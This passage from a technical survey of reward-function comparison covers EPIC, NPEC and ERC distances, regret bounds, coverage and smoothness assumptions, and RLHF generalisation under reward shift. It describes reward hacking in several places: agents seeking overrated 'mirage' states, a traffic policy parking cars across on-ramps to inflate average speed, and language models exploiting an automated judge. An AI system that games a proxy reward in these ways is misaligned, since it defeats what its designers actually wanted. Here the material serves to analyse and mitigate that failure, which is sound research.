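The procedure omits the last term of the canonical form because that term is the same for every transition and so cannot affect the correlation. The amount of computation grows as N_V × N_M because each transition needs an average over every pair.

A small batch of pairs gives only a rough estimate of m(s), but it still removes shaping completely. For every pair (x,u), R(s',u,x) contains the same −Φ(s') and R(s,u,x) contains the same −Φ(s), so both cancel as before. The leftover terms in Φ(x) average to the same constant for every transition. Sampling error therefore affects the distance between non-equivalent rewards, but the distance between equivalent rewards is still zero, apart from rounding.

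This helps explain why a modest number of samples can be enough. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses 1,024 transitions and 128 pairs, or about 131,000 combinations. In their full-precision runs, Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 of each, or about a billion combinations. They advise adding samples until the confidence interval is narrow enough. Apart from the number of samples, the main choice is the coverage distribution, whereas training a policy also requires choosing a learning algorithm, a learning rate, a batch size and several other settings.

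For the 25 comparisons in PointMass, the costs were:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Steps in the environment | Reward queries | Repetitions (seeds) | Widest 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, quick | 17 | 8,192 | 16.7 million | 3 | 0.023 |
| EPIC, full | 6,738 | 65,536 | 1.07 billion | 30 | 0.006 |
| NPEC | 29,769 | 75 million | 75 million | 3 | 0.316 |
| ERC | 1,376 | 6.55 million | 6.55 million | – | 0.016 |
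| Policy training | 14,745 | 75 million | 75 million | 3 | – |

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC against two alternatives, NPEC and ERC. The full version of EPIC took nearly two hours, partly because it ran with 30 random seeds. With three seeds, as in policy training, it would take about 11 minutes.

EPIC saves time by replacing steps in the environment with queries to the reward function. The quick version makes about 2,000 queries for every step it takes. This works well if the simulator is slow or the environment is a physical robot, and if the reward function is a small network that can process thousands of transitions at once. It helps less if the reward function is itself a large model, because the quick version still needs more than a fifth as many queries as policy training does.

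### Comparing returns instead of transitions

An agent's goal is to maximize its return, so it seems natural to compare reward functions by the returns they give to whole episodes. Researchers had already drawn scatter plots of true against learned returns. Episode return correlation (ERC) summarizes such a plot as the Pearson distance between the two sets of returns. It is easy to implement and needs only one reward query per step.

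ERC distance is not invariant to shaping when episodes start in different states. Shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of an endless episode, so the added amount differs between episodes and changes the correlation. Gleave and colleagues show that shaping can push the ERC distance arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, whatever the original rewards were.

The two-state environment shows how much shaping can distort the ERC distance. Suppose episodes never end, and a fair coin flip determines the starting state and every next state. Shaping with Φ(2) = −10 adds 10 to the return of every episode that starts in state 2. This addition varies far more between episodes than the return of R, whose standard deviation is only about 1.1. The ERC distance between R and its shaped version is therefore 0.62, even though they are equivalent. Shaping both R and −R with this potential makes the starting state cause most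 of the variation in both returns, so the ERC distance between the shaped rewards is only 0.22, although R and −R are opposites.

The problem disappears if all episodes start in the same state and either never end or all end in the same state. But many environments randomize the start state, and an engineer who receives a learned reward usually can't tell how much shaping it contains.

### Searching for the nearest equivalent reward

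Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) is another way to handle shaping and scaling. It starts from the smallest Lᵖ distance between R_B and any reward equivalent to R_A. The Lᵖ distance is the average size of the difference between two rewards, measured as the mean absolute difference for p = 1 and the root mean square difference for p = 2.

This smallest distance still depends on the units of R_B. Letting both rewards vary would not help, because one could shrink both towards zero and make any two rewards meet, even R and −R. NPEC instead divides by the distance from R_B to the nearest reward that consists only of shaping:

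NPEC(R_A, R_B) = D(R_A, R_B) / D(0, R_B)

where D is the smallest distance just described and 0 is the reward that is zero everywhere. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is unaffected by shaping or scaling either reward.

However, NPEC is not symmetric, so it is not a pseudometric. Gleave and colleagues give an example with two states in which the coverage distribution contains only transitions from a state to itself, and γ = 1, so shaping has no effect on them. R_A is 0 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, while R_B is 1 in both. With p = 1, halving R_A gives 0 and 1, which differs from R_B by 0.5 on average, so NPEC(R_A, R_B) = 0.5. In the other direction, no multiple of R_B has an average error below 1 relative to R_A, and the zero reward also has an error of 1, so NPEC(R_B, R_A) = 1.

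The search itself is a bigger practical problem. Outside small tables, NPEC has to find the best potential by training a neural network with gradient descent, alongside a scale and a constant. Training converged reliably only when the scale and constant started near their best values, so Gleave and colleagues first fitted those two by least squares. Gradient descent can still stop short of the minimum in the numerator, which makes the ratio too high, or in the denominator, which makes it too low. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Gleave and colleagues report some estimates above the theoretical maximum of 1, including one of 1.73. NPEC thus shares a fault with the rollout method, since a bad score may only mean that an optimiser failed. EPIC avoids the search because its formula gives the canonical potential directly.

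### Tests on hand-designed rewards

Gleave and colleagues tested the three distances on rewards they wrote by hand, so they knew which pairs were equivalent. The simplest environment was a three-by-three grid, where they could compute EPIC exactly. The EPIC distance between a sparse reward and a dense one was 0, even though they looked very different, because the dense reward was a scaled and shaped version of the sparse one.

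Two other grid rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, so the rollout method could treat them as the same reward. They differ when the agent strays, because Cliff has a penalty of 4 for falling off an edge. If the agent often slips, the best policy for Cliff is to walk along the top row instead of the middle, because the agent receives a penalty of 1 there but is safe from falling. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.86. The NPEC distance is about 0.55, but NPEC distinguishes poorly between larger differences. Its distances from a third reward, Penalty, to all the others were between 0.98 and 1, while the EPIC distances ranged from 0.66 to 1.

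In PointMass, the sparse reward is 1 when the agent is within 0.05 of the origin, and the dense reward adds shaping that depends on the distance from the origin. Each has a version with a penalty for strong acceleration and a version without. The EPIC distance was less than 0.001 for both equivalent pairs (sparse and dense with the penalty, and sparse and dense without it). For one of these pairs, the NPEC distance was 0.58 in one direction and 0.22 in the other, and the ERC distance was 0.56.

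ERC also gave a distance of only 0.11 between the two dense rewards, with and without the acceleration penalty, although the penalty changes the task. The shaping they share dominated both sets of returns, as in the two-state example. EPIC gave 0.51 for this pair and for the two sparse rewards.

These tests are strongest for the zero distances. Those follow from a theorem, and the tests confirm that the sampling procedure preserves them. No theorem establishes 0.27 as the right distance between Path and Cliff, and Gleave and colleagues judge the nonzero distances mainly by whether they match intuition. The HalfCheetah distances are plausible, since rewards for running forward and backward are 0.94 to 1 apart, while adding a control penalty to a reward produces a distance of only 0.17.

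Hopper has rewards for running and for backflips, each with a forward and a backward version. EPIC puts every running reward about 0.71 from every backflip reward, as if the two kinds were unrelated. ERC puts them 0.37 to 0.47 apart when both favour the same direction and at least 0.88 apart when they favour opposite directions. Because all the Hopper rewards have similar shaping, ERC can detect a real similarity that EPIC misses. Gleave and colleagues suggest that ERC may sometimes be useful for this reason, but warn against relying on it alone.

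## What the EPIC distance guarantees about regret

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Let R_A be the true reward and R_B the learned one, and let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for them. If there are finitely many states and actions, the regret under R_A of using π_B instead of π_A satisfies

J(π_A) − J(π_B) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ · D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of R_A over the coverage distribution, which puts the bound in units of reward. Dividing by 1 − γ turns a loss per step into a loss over the whole trajectory. The constant K depends on how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the two policies make.

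### The coverage constant

For every transition, K times the transition's probability under the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that π_A or π_B makes that transition at any time step. For example, if a transition makes up 1% of the coverage distribution and one of the policies makes it with probability 30% at some step, K must be at least 30. If the coverage distribution omits a transition that either policy makes, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no guarantee.

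With uniform coverage of all |S|²|A| transitions, K = |S|²|A| is always enough, whatever the dynamics, because no probability exceeds 1. A single EPIC distance therefore bounds the regret in every environment with the same states, actions and discount, whereas the rollout method measures regret only in the environment where the policy ran.

Narrower coverage gives a smaller K but a less general guarantee. A grid with 100 states and four actions has 40,000 transitions, but only 400 of them can occur if every move succeeds. Uniform coverage of those 400 reduces K from 40,000 to 400. But if the floor later becomes slippery, the agent will make transitions outside the coverage and the guarantee will no longer hold. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of the transitions that could plausibly occur. The bound is tightest when coverage resembles the behaviour of the two optimal policies,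 but finding those policies requires the training that EPIC is meant to avoid.

### From distance to regret

The proof begins by standardising each reward, canonicalising it and then dividing by its root mean square, to give S_A and S_B. These are points on a sphere, and the Pearson distance is half the straight-line distance between them, so the root mean square of S_A − S_B is 2D_EPIC.

The mean absolute value of any quantity is at most its root mean square, so the average of |S_A − S_B| over the coverage distribution is also at most 2D_EPIC.

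At each step, either policy makes any given transition with at most K times the probability that the coverage distribution assigns to it. The expected difference between S_A and S_B at that step is therefore at most 2K·D_EPIC, so the policy's discounted returns under the two rewards differ by at most 2K·D_EPIC/(1 − γ). As in the earlier bound for rewards that differ by at most δ, this difference can count once for each policy, so the regret under S_A is at most 4K·D_EPIC/(1 − γ).

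The last step is to convert this regret back to the units of R_A. Canonicalisation only adds shaping, which does not affect differences in return between policies, so the regret under R_A is the regret under S_A times the root mean square of the canonical reward. The canonical reward consists of R_A and three averages of it, each with a root mean square of at most ‖R_A‖₂, so the root mean square of the whole is at most 4‖R_A‖₂. Multiplying this 4 by the 4 in the bound on regret under S_A gives the 16 in the theorem.

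This argument relies on coverage instead of smoothness, so similar transitions need not have similar rewards. If the standardised rewards differ by e on a transition with coverage probability p, that transition alone adds p·e to the mean difference. The distance therefore cannot be arbitrarily small when there is a large error on a covered transition.

The first step of the proof assumes that canonical rewards average zero over the coverage distribution. The average is certain to be zero only if the coverage distribution draws the state, action and next state independently from the same D_S and D_A that the canonical form uses. Skalse and colleagues point out that Gleave and colleagues allow other coverage distributions, for which some of their theoretical results fail. In the two-state environment, for instance, suppose 70% of the coverage is on the move from state 1 to state 2 and 10% is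 on each of the other transitions. The Pearson distance between the reward for arriving in state 2 and the reward for changing state is then 0.56, but half the straight-line distance between the rescaled canonical rewards is 0.45.

This gap matters because Gleave and colleagues often take their coverage distribution from rollouts, in which the next state depends on the current state and action. A small change fixes the regret bound. The Pearson distance subtracts the mean from each canonical reward, and if trajectories never end, subtracting a constant is a form of shaping. The rest of the proof then holds with the largest absolute value of R_A in place of ‖R_A‖₂.

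### How loose the bound is

Skalse and colleagues tested reward distances in random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 in an environment of this size. If every reward is 1 or −1, then ‖R_A‖₂ = 1, and the bound is

16 × 4,096 × D_EPIC / 0.05 ≈ 1.3 million × D_EPIC

Returns lie between −20 and 20, so the regret cannot exceed 40. The theorem therefore adds information only if the distance is below about 0.00003, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.999999998.

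For rewards of 1 and −1, this threshold is 1/(8K) whatever the discount, because the largest possible regret also grows as 1/(1 − γ). Since K is at least 1, the theorem gives no useful bound for such rewards when their distance is above 0.125. For comparison, the Path and Cliff rewards in the small grid are 0.27 apart.

The bound is loose partly because of how it was proved. Skalse and colleagues obtained a similar bound using the largest difference between the standardised rewards on any transition, instead of the mean difference. With N equally weighted transitions, the largest difference is at most √N times the root mean square difference. Working through their proof with uniform coverage therefore gives a factor of √4,096 = 64 instead of the original 4,096, which raises the threshold to about 0.002.

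Theorem 3 of the STARC paper is also more general because it doesn't require the policies to be optimal. If π₂ has at least as high a return as π₁ under R_B, then switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the return under R_A by at most ‖R_A‖₂ times the EPIC distance times a constant that is the same for all dynamics and starting states. Allowing policies that aren't optimal is closer to practice, where training improves a policy according to the learned reward but often stops before reaching the optimum.

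A better proof could not raise the threshold much further. Suppose the 4,096 transitions have true rewards of 1 and −1 in no particular pattern, and the learned reward is wrong only for the transition in which the agent stays in its starting state. The true reward there is −1, but the learned reward is slightly above 1. The EPIC distance is only about 0.016, yet an agent that maximizes the learned reward will stay in that state forever if it can, earning a true reward of −20 even if another route would have earned 20. With uniform coverage, regret can therefore be as large as possible at a distance of 0.016.

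The regret bound is much tighter when the coverage distribution matches the two policies. An equal mixture of their transitions gives K = 2, provided that each policy's distribution over transitions does not change over time. The threshold from the original theorem is then 0.0625, which still corresponds to a correlation of more than 0.99.

### Why smoothness returns in continuous spaces

If actions or states vary continuously, a policy can stay entirely within a set of transitions that has probability zero under the coverage distribution. Suppose a learned reward for PointMass matches the true reward except that it gives 1,000 whenever the acceleration is exactly 0.3. The probability that a random acceleration is exactly 0.3 is zero, so the EPIC distance is 0 despite this error. But the optimal policy for the learned reward chooses an acceleration of 0.3 at every step. A learning algorithm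 would be unlikely to find this bonus by trial and error, but the theorem concerns optimal policies.

The problem extends beyond contrived bonuses. A transition in PointMass consists of five numbers: the acceleration, and the position and velocity before and after it. A policy that chooses one acceleration for each position and velocity produces only transitions on a thin surface in this five-dimensional space. Changing the reward on that surface can raise or lower the policy's return by any amount without changing the EPIC distance.

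Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that both rewards satisfy the Lipschitz condition with some constant L. The difference between the rewards can then change by at most 2L times the distance moved. If L is 10 and the rewards differ by 1 at some transition, they must differ by at least 0.5 at every transition within 0.025 of it. Any disagreement therefore covers a region of transitions, which sampling from the coverage distribution can detect.

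Their theorem for continuous spaces, Theorem A.16, is

J(π_A) − J(π_B) ≤ 16‖R_A‖₂ · [α·D_EPIC(R_A, R_B)/(1 − γ) + L·(B(0) + γB(1) + γ²B(2) + …)]

B(t) measures how far the two policies' transitions at time t are from the coverage distribution, taking the larger of the two distances. It is a relaxed form of the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In the relaxed form, each part of the coverage distribution may receive up to α times its probability, so less probability has to move.

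The bound holds for every α ≥ 1. A larger α increases the first term but reduces the second. In a finite environment, setting α = K makes the second term zero because no probability has to move. The formula then becomes the finite bound, which doesn't require smoothness.

L has to be the Lipschitz constant of the standardised rewards, which the proof uses, although the theorem states it for the original rewards. With the original rewards' constant, multiplying both rewards by 0.01 would reduce the second term by a factor of 10,000, because ‖R_A‖₂ and L would each shrink by a factor of 100, but the regret would fall only by a factor of 100. The standardised rewards' constant can be large even if the original reward changes gradually, because standardising a reward magnifies it if its canonical form is small.

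Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024), in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, apply this theorem to reward learning. They start with demonstrations from two experts who weigh two goals differently, such as speed and energy efficiency, and learn a series of rewards for compromises between the goals. A penalty during training keeps each new reward at chosen EPIC distances from two earlier ones. Kim and colleagues derive a regret bound from a weighted sum of these distances plus a relaxed Wasserstein term, and conclude that training can optimise the bound directly. However, the penalty contains only the distances, so it does not limit the part of the bound that grows as the policy moves away from the coverage distribution.

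### Regret as the distance approaches zero

The Wasserstein term does not depend on the EPIC distance, so Theorem A.16 alone would allow regret even at a distance of 0. Gleave and colleagues prove in Theorem A.18 that regret approaches zero as the distance does. For continuous spaces, the theorem assumes that finitely many balls of any given radius can cover the space, and that the coverage density stays above some positive number δ everywhere. As before, L must limit the slopes of the standardised rewards.

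The argument uses balls of radius r that cover the space. The difference between the standardised rewards can change by at most 2Lr over a distance of r. If the rewards differ by 6Lr or more at some point, they differ by at least 4Lr at the centre of a ball containing that point, and by at least 2Lr throughout the ball. The average difference is then at least δ × 2Lr × the volume of the ball. If the EPIC distance is small enough that the average is below this value, the rewards differ by less than 6Lr everywhere. This holds for any r > 0, however small.

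In this proof, the guaranteed error shrinks very slowly as the EPIC distance falls. A PointMass transition has five dimensions, so the volume of a ball is proportional to r⁵ and the permitted average difference is proportional to r⁶. Halving the guaranteed error therefore requires an EPIC distance 64 times smaller. The error shrinks even more slowly when transitions have more dimensions. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm that Skalse and colleagues use, the state has 11 dimensions and the action has two. A transition includes two states and an action, so it has 24 dimensions, and halving the error requires a distance about 34 million times smaller.

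Theorem A.18 also requires the policies' transitions to have a probability density, which excludes deterministic policies. This restriction is unnecessary in an ordinary box-shaped space, because the proof bounds the difference between the rewards at every point and therefore along any policy's path.

### Rewards that break the assumption

The sparse PointMass reward jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of its target zone, so it has no Lipschitz constant, and the dense version has the same jump. The continuous theorem therefore covers neither reward, though Gleave and colleagues use both to test EPIC. It does cover their Magnitude reward, which is minus the distance from the origin.

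Many practical rewards have such jumps. A robot may earn a reward only once an object is inside a box, or incur a fixed penalty for touching a wall. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp restores the Lipschitz condition, but the bound remains loose because its second term grows in proportion to L. A ramp from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01 has L = 100 before standardisation, and a ramp a tenth as wide has L = 1,000.

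The EPIC distance can still be accurate when the smoothness assumption fails. In PointMass, the target zone has a positive width, so random samples will land in it and show whether a learned reward function gives reward there. Smoothness is also unnecessary if the probability density of the policies' transitions is never more than K times that of the coverage distribution, because the argument for the finite case then applies unchanged. Noise in the dynamics can make this condition hold when rewards depend only on states. If rewards also depend on continuous actions, a deterministic optimal policy will usually violate it.

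### A small distance with the worst possible policy

Skalse and colleagues object that the EPIC bound limits regret relative to ‖R_A‖₂, the typical size of the rewards, when it should be relative to the range between the best and worst returns that any policy can obtain. These two quantities can be very different. By Theorem 4 of the STARC paper, in every environment, regret can equal the entire range even when the EPIC distance is tiny.

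For example, suppose an environment has two states and two actions, and a fair coin decides every next state. The true reward is 100 for arriving in state 2 and −100 for arriving in state 1, plus 1 for taking action a and minus 1 for taking action b. The learned reward is the same except that it favours b over a. The agent can't influence the coin, so the large rewards average to zero under every policy and only the choice of action matters. With γ = 0.95, always choosing a has an expected true return of 20, and always choosing b has one of −20. Optimising the learned reward therefore leads to the worst available policy.

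The EPIC distance between these rewards is only 0.01 under uniform distributions, because the coin dominates both of them. Raising the coin rewards to 10,000 reduces the distance to 0.0001 and leaves the regret at 40. The bound of Gleave and colleagues still holds, since ‖R_A‖₂ grows by the same factor as the distance shrinks, but it does not show how much of the 40 is safe.

In the general proof, Skalse and colleagues start with two opposite rewards, shrink them, and add the same large next-state redistribution to both. This addition does not change any policy's expected return, but it makes the two rewards nearly identical as lists of numbers. In a deterministic environment, adding large rewards for impossible transitions has the same effect.

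EPIC's small distance is more reasonable if the dynamics may change. If action a always led to state 2 and action b to state 1, a would be optimal under both rewards, and the regret would be zero. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to compare rewards without knowledge of the dynamics, and under many dynamics almost the same behaviour is optimal for these two rewards.

Any distance that ignores the dynamics and changes gradually with the reward values has this weakness. As the coin rewards grow, dividing each function by its size makes the two converge to the same function, so the distance between them must approach zero even though they remain exact opposites in the coin environment. A distance therefore has to take the dynamics into account, as the STARC distances do, to give a guarantee relative to the range of returns.

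### A large distance with no regret

The EPIC distance also gives no lower bound on regret. Skalse and colleagues regard this as a defect, because the distance can be large when the worst-case regret is low, so a better distance could exist. Gleave and colleagues had already argued that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies have the same expected return and the regret is always zero. This example works only for rewards that ignore the action, but one pair of such rewards is enough to prove the point. Any useful distance must distinguish a reward for reaching state 1 from a reward for reaching state 2, even though the regret in this environment is zero.

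Theorem 5 of the STARC paper is a stronger objection. It uses the earlier pair of rewards, which are nonzero only when the agent takes action a in state 1. The first reward is 1 if the agent stays in state 1 and ε if it moves to state 2, where ε is positive and not equal to 1. The second reward swaps these values.

Let p be the probability that the action leaves the agent in state 1, let q be the probability that it leads to state 2, and let d be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes it. The expected returns are

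J₁ = d(p + εq) and J₂ = d(εp + q)

The dynamics fix p and q, so a policy can affect only d. Both returns increase with d, unless p and q are both zero, in which case both returns are zero for every policy. The two rewards therefore rank policies identically under any dynamics and from any starting state, so using one in place of the other never causes regret.

EPIC nevertheless treats them as different. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions, the distance between them is 0.36 for ε = 0.5 and 0.76 for ε = 0.01. Two uncorrelated rewards are 0.71 apart, so a user could mistake a good learned reward for an unrelated one.

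These two rewards agree in every environment only because no other action earns anything. Suppose ε = 0.5 and both rewards also assign 0.75 to taking action b in state 1. If both actions leave the agent in state 1, a is better under the first reward, which assigns it 1, but b is better under the second, which assigns a only 0.5.

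## Disagreements on transitions that the comparison rarely samples

The coverage distribution determines how much each transition counts towards the EPIC distance. If two rewards disagree only on transitions that the comparison rarely samples, the distance stays small, but an agent that maximizes the learned reward may seek out those transitions.

A simple case shows how fast a rare error fades from the distance. Suppose rewards depend only on the next state, so canonicalisation just subtracts a constant. The learned reward is too high by e in a few states, which make up a share p of the samples, and is exact elsewhere. If the true reward has standard deviation σ and is uncorrelated with the error, then for small p the distance is about

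e√p / (2σ)

With σ = 1 and e = 10, states that make up one sample in 10,000 produce a distance of 0.05, and states that make up one in a million produce 0.005. In both cases, an agent that settles in these states collects the extra 10 at every step. If neither the coverage distribution nor D_S includes a state, its reward has no effect on the distance.

### Learned rewards in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues tested how much the choice of coverage matters in PointMaze, a simulated task in which the agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They took transitions from a policy that acts at random, an expert trained on the true reward, and a mixture that switches between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. They took D_S and D_A from the same rollouts, so changing the source changed the canonical form as well as the weights.

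Gleave and colleagues compared four learned rewards with the true one. One was learned by regression, one from preference comparisons, and two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward to distinguish expert behaviour from a policy's behaviour while the policy learns to imitate the expert. The table also includes Mirage, a reward they wrote by hand to make the distances fail.

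| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | NPEC, random | NPEC, expert | NPEC, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.0004 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.009 | 1.333 | 0.010 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | 0.817 | 2.706 | 0.488 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | 1.067 | 2.040 | 1.039 |
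| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | 0.0007 | 0.006 | 0.597 |

For the learned rewards, each EPIC distance varies by less than a factor of two across the three sources, and their ranking never changes. NPEC is far less stable. Under random rollouts, the states-only AIRL reward is 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward is, but under expert rollouts it is only twice as far. For ERC, the same ratio falls from 22 to about 1.5. Some of NPEC's variation must be optimisation error, since some estimates exceed 1, its theoretical maximum.

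EPIC is less steady when the coverage is badly chosen. Gleave and colleagues confined the random rollouts to a square 0.09 wide that excluded the goal, and the regression reward's distance rose to 0.705, while the preference reward's rose only to 0.463. The true reward presumably varies so little inside the square that small errors dominate the correlation. They also tried a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal, and there the two AIRL rewards swapped places, at 0.710 and 0.669. (Their text reports a change of order under only one distribution, but their figures show both.)

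### The Mirage reward

The Mirage reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the true goal. This state is far from where the agent starts, on the other side of the wall, so a random policy rarely reaches it. The expert is even less likely to reach it, because it is far from the best path to the goal.

Under random rollouts, Mirage therefore appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. Its distance of 0.017 is less than half that of the regression reward. But policies trained on Mirage had a mean true return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for the regression reward and −5.2 for the true reward. Only the mixture produced a sensible distance for Mirage, 0.397, next to that of an AIRL reward whose policies were almost as bad.

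With random rollouts, the wide confidence interval for Mirage was a warning sign. The 95% interval ran from 0.003 to 0.035, a relative error of about 100%, while the relative error for each learned reward was below 1%. An interval that wide suggests that the estimate depends on a handful of rare samples. There was no such sign with expert rollouts, where the estimated distance for Mirage was no larger than the estimated distance between the true reward and itself, which differs from zero only through numerical error.

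The mixture works because the expert's stretches take the agent around the wall and the random stretches then move it off the path. Sampling broadly is not enough. When Gleave and colleagues drew every component of the states and next states independently from a normal distribution, the distance was only 0.00006, because most of those samples were jumps that the agent cannot make. The mixture also needs an expert, and their expert had trained on the true reward. Outside a benchmark, an engineer would need human demonstrations or some other way to reach the far side of the wall.

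Gleave and colleagues note that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, has predictive power only for the transitions it visits. But the rollout method has an advantage here, because policy training searches for high reward and so can find an overrated state that random sampling almost never reaches.

### When a small error limits the loss

The same problem arises for any error measure averaged over a fixed dataset. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives a condition under which a small average error limits the harm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences. In the paper's setting, the state is a prompt and the action is a whole response.

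Let ε be the root mean square error of the learned reward on its training data. For each response, let w be the policy's probability of producing it divided by its probability in the data. For any policy, the expected learned and true rewards then differ by at most

C·ε, where C = √(E[w²]), averaged over the training data

The proof starts from the fact that the policy's average error equals the average, over the training data, of w times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root mean square of w times the root mean square of the error. E[w²] − 1 is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is zero when the policy matches the data.

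Suppose the learned reward is too high by 1 on 0.1% of the training data and exact elsewhere, so ε is about 0.032. A policy that produces only the overrated responses has w = 1,000 on them, so C is about 32 and the bound is 1. The policy's average error is also 1, so C and ε alone can't give a tighter bound. If the policy produces responses that never occur in the data, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

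Bounding regret requires C to be finite for both the best policy under the true reward and the policy trained on the learned reward. Tang and colleagues also point out that ε usually can't be determined from preference labels, because it is the error relative to the true reward. New prompts can make C larger, up to the product of the factor for the change in prompts and the factor for the change in responses.

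The fragile rewards that McKinney and colleagues studied are probably an example, because C is large for a fresh policy if most of the data came from a well-trained one.

RLHF normally includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log w over the policy's own responses, with w now measured against the reference model. The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(βr), where r is the learned reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty.

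This makes the coverage condition explicit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the training data came from the reference model, w cannot exceed exp(β), so C is at most exp(β/2). This limit is about 2.7, 148 and 22,000 for β = 2, 10 and 20. A small average error therefore gives a useful guarantee when the penalty is strong (small β), but the guarantee weakens exponentially as β grows.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model in which the loss occurs. Suppose a language model gives a good response 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. The true reward is 0 for the good response and −1 for the bad one, but an automated judge gives them 0 and 0.5. The judge's root mean square error is only 0.15. Optimising against the judge raises the share of bad responses to 11% at β = 5, 60% at β = 10 and more than 99% at β = 20.

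### Correlation under a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a proxy reward (one used in place of the true reward) good if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, rather than those in a dataset. Unlike EPIC, this measure doesn't canonicalise rewards, so shaping can change it. It also doesn't cover states that the reference policy avoids.

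One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under ordinary driving, when faster traffic means shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed parks its cars across the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

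Let r be the correlation under the reference policy, and let χ² compare the new policy's visits to states and actions with those of the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Each gain is the improvement over the reference policy in discounted average reward per step, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The standardised proxy equals r times the standardised true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean zero and standard deviation √(1 − r²). Moving to other states and actions can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

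With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63 standard deviations if χ² = 1, but only by 0.14 if χ² = 4. At χ² = 9 the bound is negative, so the true reward may fall. The theorem compares a policy only with the reference policy, so it can show that the policy is no worse than the reference but not how far it is from the best policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return during training. This differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, it applies to the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it chooses. In their glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Second, χ² penalises a policy much more heavily for visiting states that the reference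 policy rarely reaches. If a policy spends 1% of its time in states where the reference policy spends a millionth, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, but χ² is about 100.

The table gives the median true reward in their five environments. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
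|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to a policy worse than the reference policy. The χ² penalty prevented this in every case, but these figures are for the penalty strength that worked best, which an engineer could not pick this way without the true reward. The penalty can also limit improvement. In the pandemic case, the penalised policy gained about 1 over the reference policy, while training on the true reward gained almost 10.

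### Limiting how far the policy optimises

Stopping early is another way to keep a policy near its starting point. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats rewards as vectors and assumes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Return is linear in the visit counts, so each training step moves the policy in a direction in the same space. If that direction makes an angle φ with the proxy, the step improves the return under every reward within θ of the proxy as long as φ + θ is below 90°. Stopping before this condition fails guarantees that the true return never drops during training. It may also give up true return that further training would have gained, and the paper bounds that loss.

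*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* recommends the cruder rule of training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair used, because performance in the glucose task fell under much longer training.

With the Mirage reward, a strong penalty for leaving the expert's usual states would keep the agent away from the mirage, even if nobody knew it was there. The stopping rule, however, needs a correct value of θ. An engineer who estimated θ from expert rollouts would conclude that Mirage and the true reward were almost identical, and would let training run nearly to the end.

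### Looking for the disagreements

Broader sampling aims to find the error so that someone can correct it. The difficulty is deciding where to look. Dandapanthula and colleagues consider an engineer who can afford expert labels for only a few responses, uses them to correct an automated judge, and then trains a language model on the corrected judge. They prove that the regret, measured with the KL penalty included, is at most

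(β/2) · F · Var(error)

The variance of the corrected judge's error is calculated over the distribution that the labelled responses come from. F is the largest ratio of a response's probability under a trained model to its probability under that distribution, across models trained on the corrected judge, the true reward or any blend of the two.

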